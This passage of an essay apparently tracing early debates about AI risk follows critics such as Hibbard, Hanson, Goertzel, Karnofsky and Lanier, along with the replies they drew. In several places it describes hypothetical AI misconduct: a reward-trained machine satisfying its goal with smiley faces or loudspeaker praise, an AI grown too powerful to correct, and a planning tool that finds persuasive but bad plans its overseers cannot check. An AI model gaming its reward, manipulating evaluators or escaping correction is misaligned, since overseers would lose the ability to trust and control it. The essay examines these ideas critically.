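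At Stanford, Merkle wanted more research into whether nanotechnology favours attackers or defenders before anyone gave anything up. Joy asked him whether biological weapons favour attackers or defenders, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. Someone who summarised the event on Slashdot found this embarrassing. A reader who had also been there thought Merkle was right, and recalled a show of hands in which about half the hall thought nanotechnology favoured attack, a third thought defence, and over two-thirds wanted more study. Still, people had been working on biological weapons for decades by then, so Merkle's uncertainty suggests that research might not settle the question in time.

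Joy never convincingly explained how to enforce relinquishment, and his critics won that argument. But a dangerous technology is a worse problem if nobody can stop it.

### Who would decide what the machines want?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that governments had to control AI and that the Singularity Institute was wrong to leave them out. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted to SL4 in May 2003, Hibbard (2003) argued that rich organisations would own the most powerful machines, and that these organisations, not their researchers, would choose the goals. Companies would choose profit, and governments military and political power. He thought only a public movement pushing for regulation could make them protect everyone else.

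He also criticised the Institute's guidelines for relying on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, which would let an organisation define them to suit itself. The guidelines' definition of friendliness required an AI that already understood most of humanity in depth, and Hibbard asked what values would guide the machine while it was still learning.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He admitted that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and had to specify how to teach the AI before anyone could call it finished. But he conceded nothing on politics. "There is nothing to fight over", he wrote, because the danger was that somebody would destroy the world by accident. He argued that people who wanted an AI to make them rich or powerful wouldn't understand the subject well enough to get what they wanted, so they were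 only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He found it hard to believe that anyone who did understand it would use it for something so petty.

That last step is weak, because many brilliant people have worked for bad governments, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence that skill at building friendly machines would go with good character. His reply works only as long as nobody can control an AI at all. Once a team can choose an AI's goals, the most important question is whose goals they are, and Hibbard was right to ask it early.

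Later that month Ben Goertzel, the AI developer who had once asked Yudkowsky how to make Webmind friendly, suggested that Yudkowsky and Hibbard really disagreed about speed. In what people on the list called a hard takeoff, a machine would improve itself from modest beginnings to superintelligence too quickly for any regulator to act. A gradual, or soft, takeoff would leave time for inspections and laws. Hibbard agreed that timing mattered. He thought the first intelligent machines were perhaps decades away, with the singularity years or decades after that. Yet Hibbard, one of the Institute's most persistent critics, put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, a more confident prediction of disaster than most of the people giving the warnings had made.

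Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that he said no previous advocate of regulation had met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". On 29 May, Hibbard proposed requiring human happiness to be the only initial value of any device that could learn and perform more than N operations per second. He guessed that N might be 10^15, high enough to exempt most ordinary software. Manufacturers would build chips that stopped working when somebody linked too many of them without a certificate, inspectors would sit in on design teams, and treaties would create an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. Hibbard acknowledged weaknesses in his proposal, including that someone might reach human-level intelligence with a computer ten thousand times slower than his limit.

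The draft was rough, but it had the detail the challenge called for. Yudkowsky attacked the value it required, saying that a machine seeking happiness in human faces and voices could meet that goal with drugs, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He also wrote that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and left readers to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

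By December 2005 the Institute had a newer theory, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, agreed that the new theory had got rid of the undefined terms. But he thought it still left out politics, and he doubted that such a small group could reach true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If the group did get there first, he expected the government to take over the project.

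### Smiles and smiley faces

By June 2006, Yudkowsky had circulated a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk, which criticised a 2001 paper by Hibbard. The paper proposed training fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their main goal. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would end up covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

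Hibbard thought this absurd, because any machine clever enough to take over a galaxy could surely tell a drawing from a person. Yudkowsky (2006) answered in *Two draft papers* with a well-known and possibly apocryphal story about a program that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the program learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He argued that a much larger program with the same training would have made the same mistake.

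Yudkowsky later argued, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply of 15 June, that a clever machine can certainly tell smileys from smiles but may still count smileys as good. In his example, the trainers show the machine three smiles marked "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". It then meets eighteen new things, among them two smiles, three smileys, and some galaxies and tiny factories. The training examples don't strictly rule out any of the 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort these into "plus" and "minus". The trainers want only the smiles marked "plus", but a machine that also marked the smileys "plus" would still have sorted every training example correctly.

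While the machine is weak, it can't manufacture smileys, so its trainers never get a chance to correct it for doing so. It may be too powerful to correct by the time it can manufacture them.

Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people about categories would learn to sort things as they do. By then he had also replaced the hard-wired version with a design, published in 2004, in which the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness and the people it currently recognised would correct it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" might also count as agreement.

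Yudkowsky had the better argument about that safeguard. A machine can understand what people meant and still pursue something else, as Bostrom had also said about the paperclip maker. But Hibbard was right that the smiley-face example doesn't prove that every method based on learning from rewards must fail, and Yudkowsky didn't prove it another way. He told Hibbard that he had other work to do and would add a footnote linking to Hibbard's response. Hibbard didn't think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, so he was content with a design that made it more likely.

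### One machine or a whole economy

Goertzel had said in 2003 that the argument depended on speed. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated speed at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both wrote for, mostly in November and December 2008. Hanson accepted that machines could come to do what people do. He thought the most likely route was to copy scanned human brains into computers, and he expected economic growth to accelerate enormously as a result. But he disputed that a single project could get so far ahead that it took over the world.

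Hanson based his forecast on the history of growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, about every thousand years once they farmed, and about every fifteen years in the industrial age. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and the shift to industry multiplied it by more than 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

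Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. But in the earlier transitions, no single farm or factory had outgrown the rest of the world. Useful inventions spread as people copied and traded them, and most progress came from many small improvements. Hanson expected machine intelligence to spread the same way, with many firms buying and selling parts of it.

Yudkowsky answered that the agricultural and industrial revolutions had left the human brain unchanged. A machine that could rewrite its own way of thinking would change what produces inventions, so he thought those revolutions were a poor guide to its effects. He preferred to compare humans with chimpanzees. Our brains are about three or four times as large as theirs and broadly similar in design, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He took this as a sign that a modest improvement in the right place can have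 enormous effects.

Hanson distrusted arguments built on new abstractions that nobody had tested against other cases. The chimpanzee comparison is open to that complaint because it is only one example, and because much of what separates us from chimpanzees is knowledge accumulated and shared over thousands of generations. That is closer to Hanson's picture of progress than to Yudkowsky's. But Hanson's own pattern rested on only two transitions, and he had to estimate the earlier growth rates from very little evidence.

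Hanson and Yudkowsky finished without agreeing, and neither had a measurement that could settle the question. The future Hanson expected wouldn't necessarily be safe for humans either. He hoped that machines would respect human property because they would need the same laws to deal with one another. Yudkowsky thought that much cleverer minds could apply those laws among themselves and exclude humans. Still, if Hanson was right, people would see the danger growing in many places at once and would have some chance to correct mistakes.

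### From possible to highly likely

Goertzel was an adviser to the Singularity Institute and was also building a rival kind of AI. He had recently written about his project, and people influenced by the Institute had left hostile comments. In October 2010, he published his objection, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, to answer them.

In the text republished by IEET, a technology think tank, the "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without the Institute's safeguards was "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". Goertzel complained that he couldn't find a clear argument for this and had to put one together himself. In his reconstruction, an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, fail to match our complicated and fragile values, and not keep us around.

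He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he didn't accept the premises. He argued that programmers would choose a design and then teach it, much as parents bring up a child, rather than pick a mind at random. He doubted that roughly human values would break down as the machine grew, and he thought a very sudden takeoff was unlikely. He also asked what "provably" could mean, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions that somebody has to judge reasonable. He proposed building early systems and studying them instead.

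People who sided with the Institute replied that Goertzel had misplaced the difficulty. They worried more that programmers would never manage to give a machine roughly human values, and would settle for something crude, than that such values would later decay. The reply is fair, and Hibbard's smiles illustrate it. But it supports "this could easily go wrong" better than "highly likely", and the Institute had published no calculation that led from the first claim to the second.

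Goertzel also said plainly that advanced AI carried significant risks. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) returned to the subject. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, began by listing things they seemed to agree on, including that humanity was on a risky course. They disagreed about how likely disaster was and whether building AI step by step would reveal the problems in time.

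### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted the most thorough outside review of the Institute on Less Wrong, explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to it. He had read a good deal of the Institute's work and talked to its staff, so his criticism was based on more than headlines.

Karnofsky's best-known point was that the Institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool. It finds a good route and displays it, and the user can follow or ignore it. An agent would choose the route and drive the car. Most software is a tool, so Karnofsky expected very advanced AI to begin as one too. Someone could ask it for a plan, read the plan, and decide against it. People could even use such a tool to study how to build an agent safely.

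He also argued that the Institute's own goal was extremely dangerous. It hoped to work out a theory of friendliness and then launch an enormously powerful agent based on it, with little chance to correct an error. A subtle mistake in the theory might cause the disaster the Institute was trying to prevent. This objection applied the Institute's reasoning to its own programme, and it is hard to see how anyone who believed that human values were fragile could dismiss it.

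Yudkowsky replied in June, mainly about tools. Google Maps is harmless, he argued, because programmers know exactly what a short route is and drivers can see whether the map makes sense. But to compare plans for curing a disease or running an economy, a program has to predict how the world will respond, including how people will react to the plan itself. If it looks for the plan that its readers will rate most highly, it may find one that is persuasive but not good, and nobody could check a plan with millions of steps by reading it.

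He added that AI researchers usually thought in terms of agents, so the Institute could hardly be blamed for doing the same. His stronger point was that the tool was one of many proposals that looked safe until a specialist examined them, which was a reason to employ specialists.

This answer shows that a tool isn't automatically safe, but not that it is as dangerous as an agent. A person who can reject the tool's plans provides some protection, even if the tool can sometimes persuade them to agree. Commercial pressure is the more serious threat to Karnofsky's distinction. Once a tool's advice is nearly always right, its owner saves time and money by letting it act without asking, and a competitor who insists on reading every plan will fall behind.

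Karnofsky had also criticised the Institute itself for having little to show for its years of work and too few impressive outsiders willing to vouch for it. Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He replied that the organisation had been badly run in the past and listed the improvements he and his colleagues had been making.

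## Was it fair to call the fear paranoia, mental illness or religion?

Karnofsky judged the Institute partly by its record and by who would vouch for it, which is sensible for someone deciding where donors' money should go. Other critics tried to explain why anyone held the belief, comparing it to a religion, a cult or an illness. Some mixed these comparisons with serious arguments.

### Joy and the Unabomber

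Joy made himself easier to criticize by quoting Theodore Kaczynski at length. Over 17 years, Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and injured many others, including Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy first read the passage in Kurzweil's book, where Kaczynski's name appears only on the next page. He then handed the book to friends and watched how they reacted when they discovered who had written the passage.

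The passage was the same before and after Joy's friends turned the page and learned that Kaczynski wrote it, so any change in their opinion of the argument came from knowing who the author was. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, "criminally insane". But he saw some merit in the reasoning, and wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument". He also showed his friends Moravec's passage about the marsupials, which he found "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski. Joy could have made most of his case by quoting Moravec, a respected roboticist, without quoting Kaczynski.

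No court ruled that Kaczynski was insane. In January 1998 Sally Johnson, a prison psychiatrist who examined him for the court, provisionally diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia but found him competent to stand trial. Kaczynski denied that he was ill and pleaded guilty later that month, so no jury considered his sanity. His passage is about what would follow *if* machines did everything better than people, and readers can check its reasoning without knowing whether he was ill.

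The association between Joy's essay and Kaczynski gave people something to mock, as Kilty did with his remark about a man in a Montana cabin. Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, a notice about a different essay, ran under the joke heading "from the una-bummer dept.", although Lanier doubted that Joy's robots were coming. Two jokes don't show how many readers gave up on Joy when they reached Kaczynski's name, and *Brill's Content* still called Joy's essay brilliant.

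### Lanier's "eschatology"

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", six beliefs he found among his friends and colleagues in computing. The editor who wrote the notice summed up his case, admittedly uncharitably, as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded", and there is some of that in the essay.

The first five beliefs are roughly that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, that subjective experience doesn't matter, that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that Moore's law will make software better as well as faster. The sixth is that computers will soon overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this an "eschatology", a theological term for a doctrine about the end of the world. He also compared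 attempts to prove that a computer could be conscious with attempts to prove that God exists.

But he applied the comparison to himself too. He wrote that deciding which beings deserve empathy is "ultimately a matter of faith", and that he left computers out because of his own faith. So he claimed no advantage over his opponents on consciousness. He asked readers to judge his case against the sixth belief separately, because it was about how real computers behave.

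Lanier also offered a "neo-Freudian" explanation of Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed a test for machine intelligence. A British court had convicted Turing for a homosexual relationship and made him take hormones, and he died in 1954, apparently by suicide. Lanier wondered whether Turing had argued for machine sentience in this last period to escape from sexuality and death "by becoming a computer".

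This cannot be the origin of the idea, because Turing was lecturing on intelligent machines in 1947 and published his test in October 1950, before his conviction in March 1952. Even if the conviction had come first, Turing's unhappiness could not show whether a machine can think.

### A real argument about software

Lanier's argument about software was much better. For computers to design their own successors, somebody has to write the program that starts the process, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could. Some of his colleagues hoped that software would evolve by itself. He wrote that more than a decade of work on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general.

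Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour, but on his new and far faster laptop it had to run overnight. One reason was that there was more to index, and for many tasks the work grows faster than the data. If the number of steps grows with the square of the data, doubling both the data and the computer's speed makes the task take twice as long, because the computer has four times as many steps to do at twice the speed. Lanier's other reasons were that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and that large programs fill up with old code that nobody dares to remove. He also wrote that software "breaks before it bends", meaning that it tends to fail outright rather than adapt.

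Lanier's most interesting point about self-improvement was that, in every example he knew, the part of a system that changes quickly can't change very much. He was replying to colleagues who imagined a program that would grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Germs adapt to a new drug within years, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. If the same is true of programs, an AI could improve quickly at first and then get stuck on foundations it can't easily alter. That is a reason to expect a low r, the figure on which the intelligence explosion depends, and hardly anyone else had offered such a reason by 2000.

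Lanier left open whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of its nature. He said that if the forecasts had any credibility, this was "the single most important question related to the future of mankind". He was extrapolating from fifty years of disappointing software, which is reasonable, but a new method could break the pattern. He also called bad software our best insurance for long-term survival. Joy had worried that unreliable engineering would make powerful machines dangerous, while Lanier thought it would keep machines from becoming powerful. Both could be right if software became good enough to act on its own before it became reliable.

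### Replies to Lanier

Edge, the website that published the essay, also published replies. McCarty (2000) reproduced parts of two of them in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, a message to a mailing list for humanities scholars.

The historian George Dyson thought lousy code would bring "the digital universe to life", because it pushes programmers to tolerate faults as living cells do. He cited a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann on building reliable organisms from unreliable parts. The basic method is redundancy. If three parts each give the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and the machine takes the majority answer, it is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But this works only if the parts fail independently, and three copies of the same faulty program will make the same mistake. Dyson was therefore too quick to claim that lousy code on reliable hardware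 gives the same results as reliable code on lousy hardware.

Lanier had wondered in the essay whether the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are a kind of computer, also accepted the coming cataclysm. Dennett asked whether the totalists' dream was impossible or whether the danger was that they might succeed. He thought the best reading of Lanier combined the two, and that people who took the mistaken dream seriously would create something else that was evil. He also warned that Lanier would attract admirers who wanted only "a Voice on Our Side against the Godless Machines".

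On the Extropians list, Jacques Du Pasquier quoted a blunter line from Dennett, "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to." That was unfair to Lanier's passages on software. According to Du Pasquier, Dennett also called it a foolish fantasy to expect cell repair to bring physical immortality soon. So a person could accept the philosophy Lanier disliked and still reject much of the eschatology.

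In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil complained that Lanier had misrepresented him, and said Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", being so immersed in today's difficulties that one misses the long-term trend. He gave the example of biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. The work would take 10,000 years at a constant pace, but only 14 if the pace doubled every year.

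Kurzweil explained away an opponent's belief by pointing to the opponent's state of mind, much as Lanier had done with Turing, but he also gave a reason that people could check. His example is weak because it assumes a steady doubling, and Lanier's complaint was that software hadn't had one.

The charge of religion was just as easy to turn against those who made it. In the message Du Pasquier was answering, Colin Hales, who was trying to build AI himself, wrote that Lanier thought it was religion to believe AI is possible. Hales added, "I think it's religion to hope that it can't."

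### The "Robot Cult"

By 2007 the comparison had become harsher. In October, Dale Carrico, who had a doctorate in rhetoric, wrote on his blog Amor Mundi about people he considered members of a "Robot Cult". A commenter called Utilitarian listed ten of Carrico's views under *The Superlative Summary* and answered them one by one. The eighth view was that people who looked forward to the Singularity were religious cultists and psychologically unusual.

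Utilitarian agreed that the motives were partly similar, but replied that people take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics to get well, so the motive doesn't show which treatment works. Utilitarian thought the same comparison would also apply to environmentalism, socialism and animal welfare, and that the only way to make progress was to examine the substance.

Another commenter, jimf, accepted that the arguments were plausible on the surface but said that nobody inside the movement could analyse them impartially, "because of the cultism". He used a definition from a book by Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad, in which a cult is a group whose leader is "unchallengeable and considered infallible". Utilitarian answered that the movement had many prominent figures who criticised one another, though Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky each had some uncritical fans.

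The mailing lists mostly support Utilitarian. SL4 members discussed Hibbard's criticisms at length, and jimf himself pasted an exchange from 2004 in which Goertzel suspected that the kind of control Michael Wilson wanted over an AI was impossible. When Lanier's essay reached the Extropians in September 2000, the opening message, *Lanier's losing his edge?*, called him "not stupid" and invited members to take the essay apart. Dan Fabulich replied the same day that the essay was "a fantastically good piece of work", which is not how cults usually receive an attack. The Institute is a harder case because it was small and relied heavily on one theorist, but its critics also got long replies.

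Utilitarian also said that it would be most useful for people smarter than Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky to examine the problem carefully, and that the Institute could succeed only if it attracted so much talent that Yudkowsky's contributions became "relatively unimportant". jimf asked whether Utilitarian realised how much this sounded like "cultspeak". The comparison seems unfair, because asking outsiders to check the work is evidence against being a cult.

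Still, jimf was right that a group can't learn much from its members' agreement if it selects them for agreeing. Utilitarian proposed to solve this by surveying AI researchers systematically, as climate scientists had done with experts on warming, and offered to help pay for the survey.

### How well does religion fit?

Later that month, Carrico (2007) wrote in *Superlative Church* that these movements were "too much like straightforward faiths", with a particular heaven in mind. He objected that the believers saw themselves as champions of science and had praised the same visionaries and technologies for two decades, though he had no objection to faith itself. One commenter, whom jimf addressed as Eric Yu, complained that Carrico had never explained exactly why the predictions were wrong, or why being like a cult was bad. jimf replied that Carrico had never called the predictions impossible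 and had only suggested that they didn't justify such fervour.

The comparison to religion fits the hopes for superintelligent AI better than the fears. Carrico said the movement had borrowed the idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being from theology. Yudkowsky once believed something close to this, but his warnings began when he stopped assuming that a superintelligence would be good. The AI in Bostrom's paperclip example has enormous power, but its goals don't include saving anyone.

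Lanier also accused the totalists of believing in "historical predestination". The charge is fairly accurate for Moravec, who expected robots to succeed us. It doesn't fit Joy, who wanted to stop the technology, or the Institute, which thought the outcome depended on what programmers did beforehand.

Lanier wrote in a later book, extracted on the website of the bookseller Powell's, that the Singularity and the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven, "can never be verified by the living". This is a good point about copying a mind into a computer, since nobody else could be sure the copy was conscious. It also applies to a machine that kills everyone in an instant. But people could check many earlier steps, such as whether machines were getting better at programming or resisted correction.

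The failed dates are a closer match to religion. In the 1840s, followers of the American preacher William Miller set new dates for the return of Christ as earlier ones passed. Good also moved his date for the ultraintelligent machine. A reasonable person should revise a forecast that fails, but someone who keeps the conclusion and changes only the date deserves less trust each time.

jimf also worried about fanaticism, and quoted a 1959 interview with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell said that if being wrong would be utterly disastrous, people should act only on what is *probably* true. His example was burning heretics, which would be a terrible thing to do if the theology had even a slight chance of being false. Utilitarian replied that the rule would forbid most political action and medical research, because one person's contribution almost never has a better than even chance of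 making the difference.

Russell's rule makes more sense for actions that could themselves cause a disaster. Studying how to make AI safe wouldn't cause one, even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Rushing to build a superintelligence by 2010 might have, so the rule is a better objection to Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 than to his later warnings.

### What the clinical words mean

In jimf's view, some enthusiasts also showed a bias close to a lack of ability, which he illustrated by quoting a website on narcissistic personality disorder. Utilitarian agreed that narcissistic traits were over-represented among transhumanists. Neither had measured anything, and people can't diagnose strangers from their posts, though they can compare a belief with what psychiatrists mean by a delusion.

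American psychiatrists at the time used the fourth edition of their association's diagnostic manual (1994, revised 2000). It defined a delusion as a false belief about external reality, based on faulty inference, that a person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. It excluded beliefs ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture, such as articles of religious faith. By that standard, calling the fear a religion was a reason not to call it a delusion.

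The exemption for subcultures would probably cover the members of SL4 too, but that gives their beliefs little support, because the exemption keeps psychiatrists from treating every unusual creed as an illness, whether or not the creed is true. The manual also had a separate diagnosis for someone who takes on the delusion of a person they are close to. Someone persuaded by a published argument is different, because others can read the argument and check it for mistakes.

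Resistance to evidence is the most important part of the definition. In 2000 nobody had obvious proof that machines would never surpass people, or that they would be safe if they did. The lack of such proof doesn't make the warning true, but it means the warning didn't meet the definition. Yudkowsky's two changes of mind suggest that he could give up a belief, but both made him more worried, so they don't show that he would have responded as well to reassuring evidence.

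A person who is paranoid in the manual's sense typically believes that other people are harassing, persecuting or cheating them. The warnings about AI were mostly about an indifferent machine that would endanger everyone, including its builders.

In everyday speech, "paranoid" means only that someone is more afraid than the danger warrants. That could have been true of the people giving the warnings. But a critic has to estimate the danger before judging the fear excessive, so calling it paranoid adds an insult without answering the argument.

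### When the messenger is evidence

The genetic fallacy is tempting because explaining where a belief came from often feels like refuting it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but once chemists had tested the structure, the dream no longer mattered. Supporters of AI committed the fallacy too. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist, accused Carrico of "RobotGodphobia" and compared it to homophobia, but that accusation doesn't answer any of Carrico's criticisms.

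Still, people who have no time to check a warning are right to consider who is giving it. Suppose 1,000 groups each announce an unprecedented disaster, and 100 of them are right. A listener who knows nothing else should give any one group a 10 percent chance of being right. Now suppose that 60 percent of the mistaken groups make grand claims, lack credentials and love science fiction, compared with 30 percent of the correct ones. This description fits 540 mistaken groups and 30 correct ones, so a listener who meets such a group should lower the chance to 30 in 570, or about 5 percent.

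The numbers are invented, but they show how limited this kind of evidence is. The group's strange manner roughly halves the chance that it is right, to 5 percent, which is still well above the 1 percent at which Bostrom thought an existential risk deserved serious attention. To push the chance below 1 percent, the traits would have to be more than eleven times as common among false alarmists as among people whose warnings are right. Counting each odd trait as separate evidence would lower the chance faster, but it would be a mistake, because people who love science fiction often also make grand claims about the future.

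Utilitarian distinguished between personal criticisms that are informative and those that aren't. Kurzweil might be biased by his fear of death and the money he made from his books, Bostrom by his ties to transhumanism, and Yudkowsky by what Utilitarian called his "seeming messiah complex". These are reasons to check the parts of their work where such a bias would do the most damage. Kurzweil's possible biases would justify extra suspicion of his prediction that he might live forever, for example, but they give little reason to doubt the chip speeds he used to make it.

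Such traits matter less once the argument is available to read. A mathematician may reasonably ignore a letter from a stranger who claims to have proved a theorem, because most such claims are wrong. But a mathematician who has read the proof can judge it by its steps, whoever sent it. The case about AI was never as clear as a proof. Readers could check whether a machine with a fixed goal would have reason to protect that goal. They had to rely more on someone's judgement about how fast a machine might improve itself, so the author's record of bad forecasts still mattered on that question.

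The calculation also assumes that odd people are less common among those who turn out to be right, which may not hold for a new cause. Utilitarian pointed out that many activists join a popular cause for status, while the first people to campaign over HIV had special reasons, such as losing someone they loved to it. The philosopher Peter Singer was, in Utilitarian's view, less talented than Derek Parfit, but Singer was motivated to take his ideas to the public and helped start the animal welfare movement. In 2000, someone with a good career and an ordinary wish for respect had little reason to devote that career to superintelligence.

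If unusual people start most neglected causes, including the good ones, a listener learns less from their oddness. Suppose the traits in the example describe 50 percent of the correct groups instead of 30. The chance that the group is right then falls only from 10 percent to about 8.5. Oddness is still no reason to trust a group, since the founders of worthless causes are odd too.

When there is other evidence for a claim, the mental health of the person making it may matter little, as the case of the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis shows. In 1847 he made the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 11 percent in 1846 to about 1 percent in 1848. Many colleagues rejected his explanation. In 1865 he was behaving so strangely that colleagues had him committed to an asylum, where he died two weeks later. His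 breakdown did not change the clinic's death rates, which anyone could look up. The people warning about AI had no comparable evidence.

### Paranoia as a working method

Yudkowsky imagined a perfect AI that gives its programmers no cause for anxiety. In a footnote to that passage, he said he still wanted programmers to stay "professionally paranoid", however reassuring the evidence. He also wrote there that a programmer who feels no anxiety is "very far from perfect".

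Out of context, staying paranoid whatever the evidence sounds uncomfortably like the manual's description of a delusion. The difference is that a delusion is a belief, while this kind of paranoia is a way of acting. Suppose a programmer has tested an AI until the chance of a fatal flaw is only 1 in 1,000, and another week of testing would halve it. If the flaw would kill six billion people, that week saves three million lives on average. The programmer can believe that the AI is almost certainly safe and still have excellent reasons to keep looking for flaws.

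Computer security experts routinely work this way, and nobody thinks they are ill for it. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky distinguished security mindset from ordinary paranoia. An ordinary paranoid thinks of ways an attacker might get in and blocks each one, while someone with a security mindset tries to design the system so that its safety depends on as few assumptions as possible. For example, a website can guard its file of passwords, but a careful designer also assumes that somebody will steal the file and stores the passwords only in scrambled form, so that the thief can't easily read them.

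This defence covers how the Institute wanted to build an AI, but not everything its founder, Yudkowsky, said about the future. An engineer can assume the worst without showing that it is likely. But Yudkowsky also made forecasts, such as a 5 percent chance that a researcher's new program was about to set off the Singularity, and anyone who announces a probability should expect others to check it.

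## When did the warnings gain a hearing, and who still ridicules them?

AI researchers began examining such claims as a profession in 2008. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was then president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose remark about Mars later became famous. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about AI's long-term future.

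### A sceptical panel

The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, in a meeting modeled on one held in 1975 about the risks of recombinant DNA. According to Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, one of its three groups studied the more speculative long-term outcomes. That August, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The chairs didn't report the reasoning behind this skepticism, so outsiders couldn't tell which step of the warning the panel had rejected.

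Horvitz also told the *New York Times* that "technologists are replacing religion", and then made a comparison to the Rapture. Strudelkugel highlighted the first remark in a Slashdot post, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*. A computer scientist wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that the newspaper's front-page story read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

At least one panelist, David McAllester, disagreed with the verdict. He chaired the group on long-term control and thought the singularity would definitely come eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. He had also called machines that design better machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

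In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had felt they were "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

### From "crackpots" to "not real experts"

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the arguments about self-improvement, arbitrary goals and the pursuit of resources together in one long academic treatment. Many AI researchers dismissed it as philosophy. The book is philosophy, but calling it that doesn't identify a mistake in it.

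But famous people were now repeating the warning. In April 2014 Stephen Hawking published an article on the danger with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and the physicist Max Tegmark. In October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Russell's support mattered most within the field because he had co-written its standard textbook, but some machine-learning researchers dismissed him as belonging to the older, rule-based school of AI.

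The blogger Scott Alexander described the shift in his 2015 post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. When he first became interested in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates spoke up, people told him instead that no real experts believed in it. *Popular Science* ran an article headed "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". Alexander replied with a list of prominent AI researchers who expected superhuman machines, feared them, or both. It included Russell, McAllester and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

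Alexander's list is enough to refute the claim that no real experts were worried. It can't show how many were worried, because he picked people for their strong statements, and one of them, Moravec, welcomed the robots. Alexander also thought the two sides were closer than they looked. He agreed with the sceptics' repeated claims that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be foolish.

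In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, published an open letter asking for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including DeepMind's three founders. People on both sides could easily sign the letter because it didn't mention extinction. Even a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could want software to do what its users intend.

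### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng said in 2015 that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People quoted the line for years, usually to get a laugh, but it contains an objection. Nobody has landed on Mars yet, so anyone planning for overpopulation there is working on a remote problem with almost no information.

Ng's Mars comparison assumes that superintelligence is very far off, which he was well placed to judge but couldn't know. It also assumes that the problem would build up slowly and visibly. A Martian colony would take generations to fill, and its governors could track the population. Good and Yudkowsky had argued that machine intelligence might develop without such warning. Russell answered that the field was more like a project to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe on arrival.

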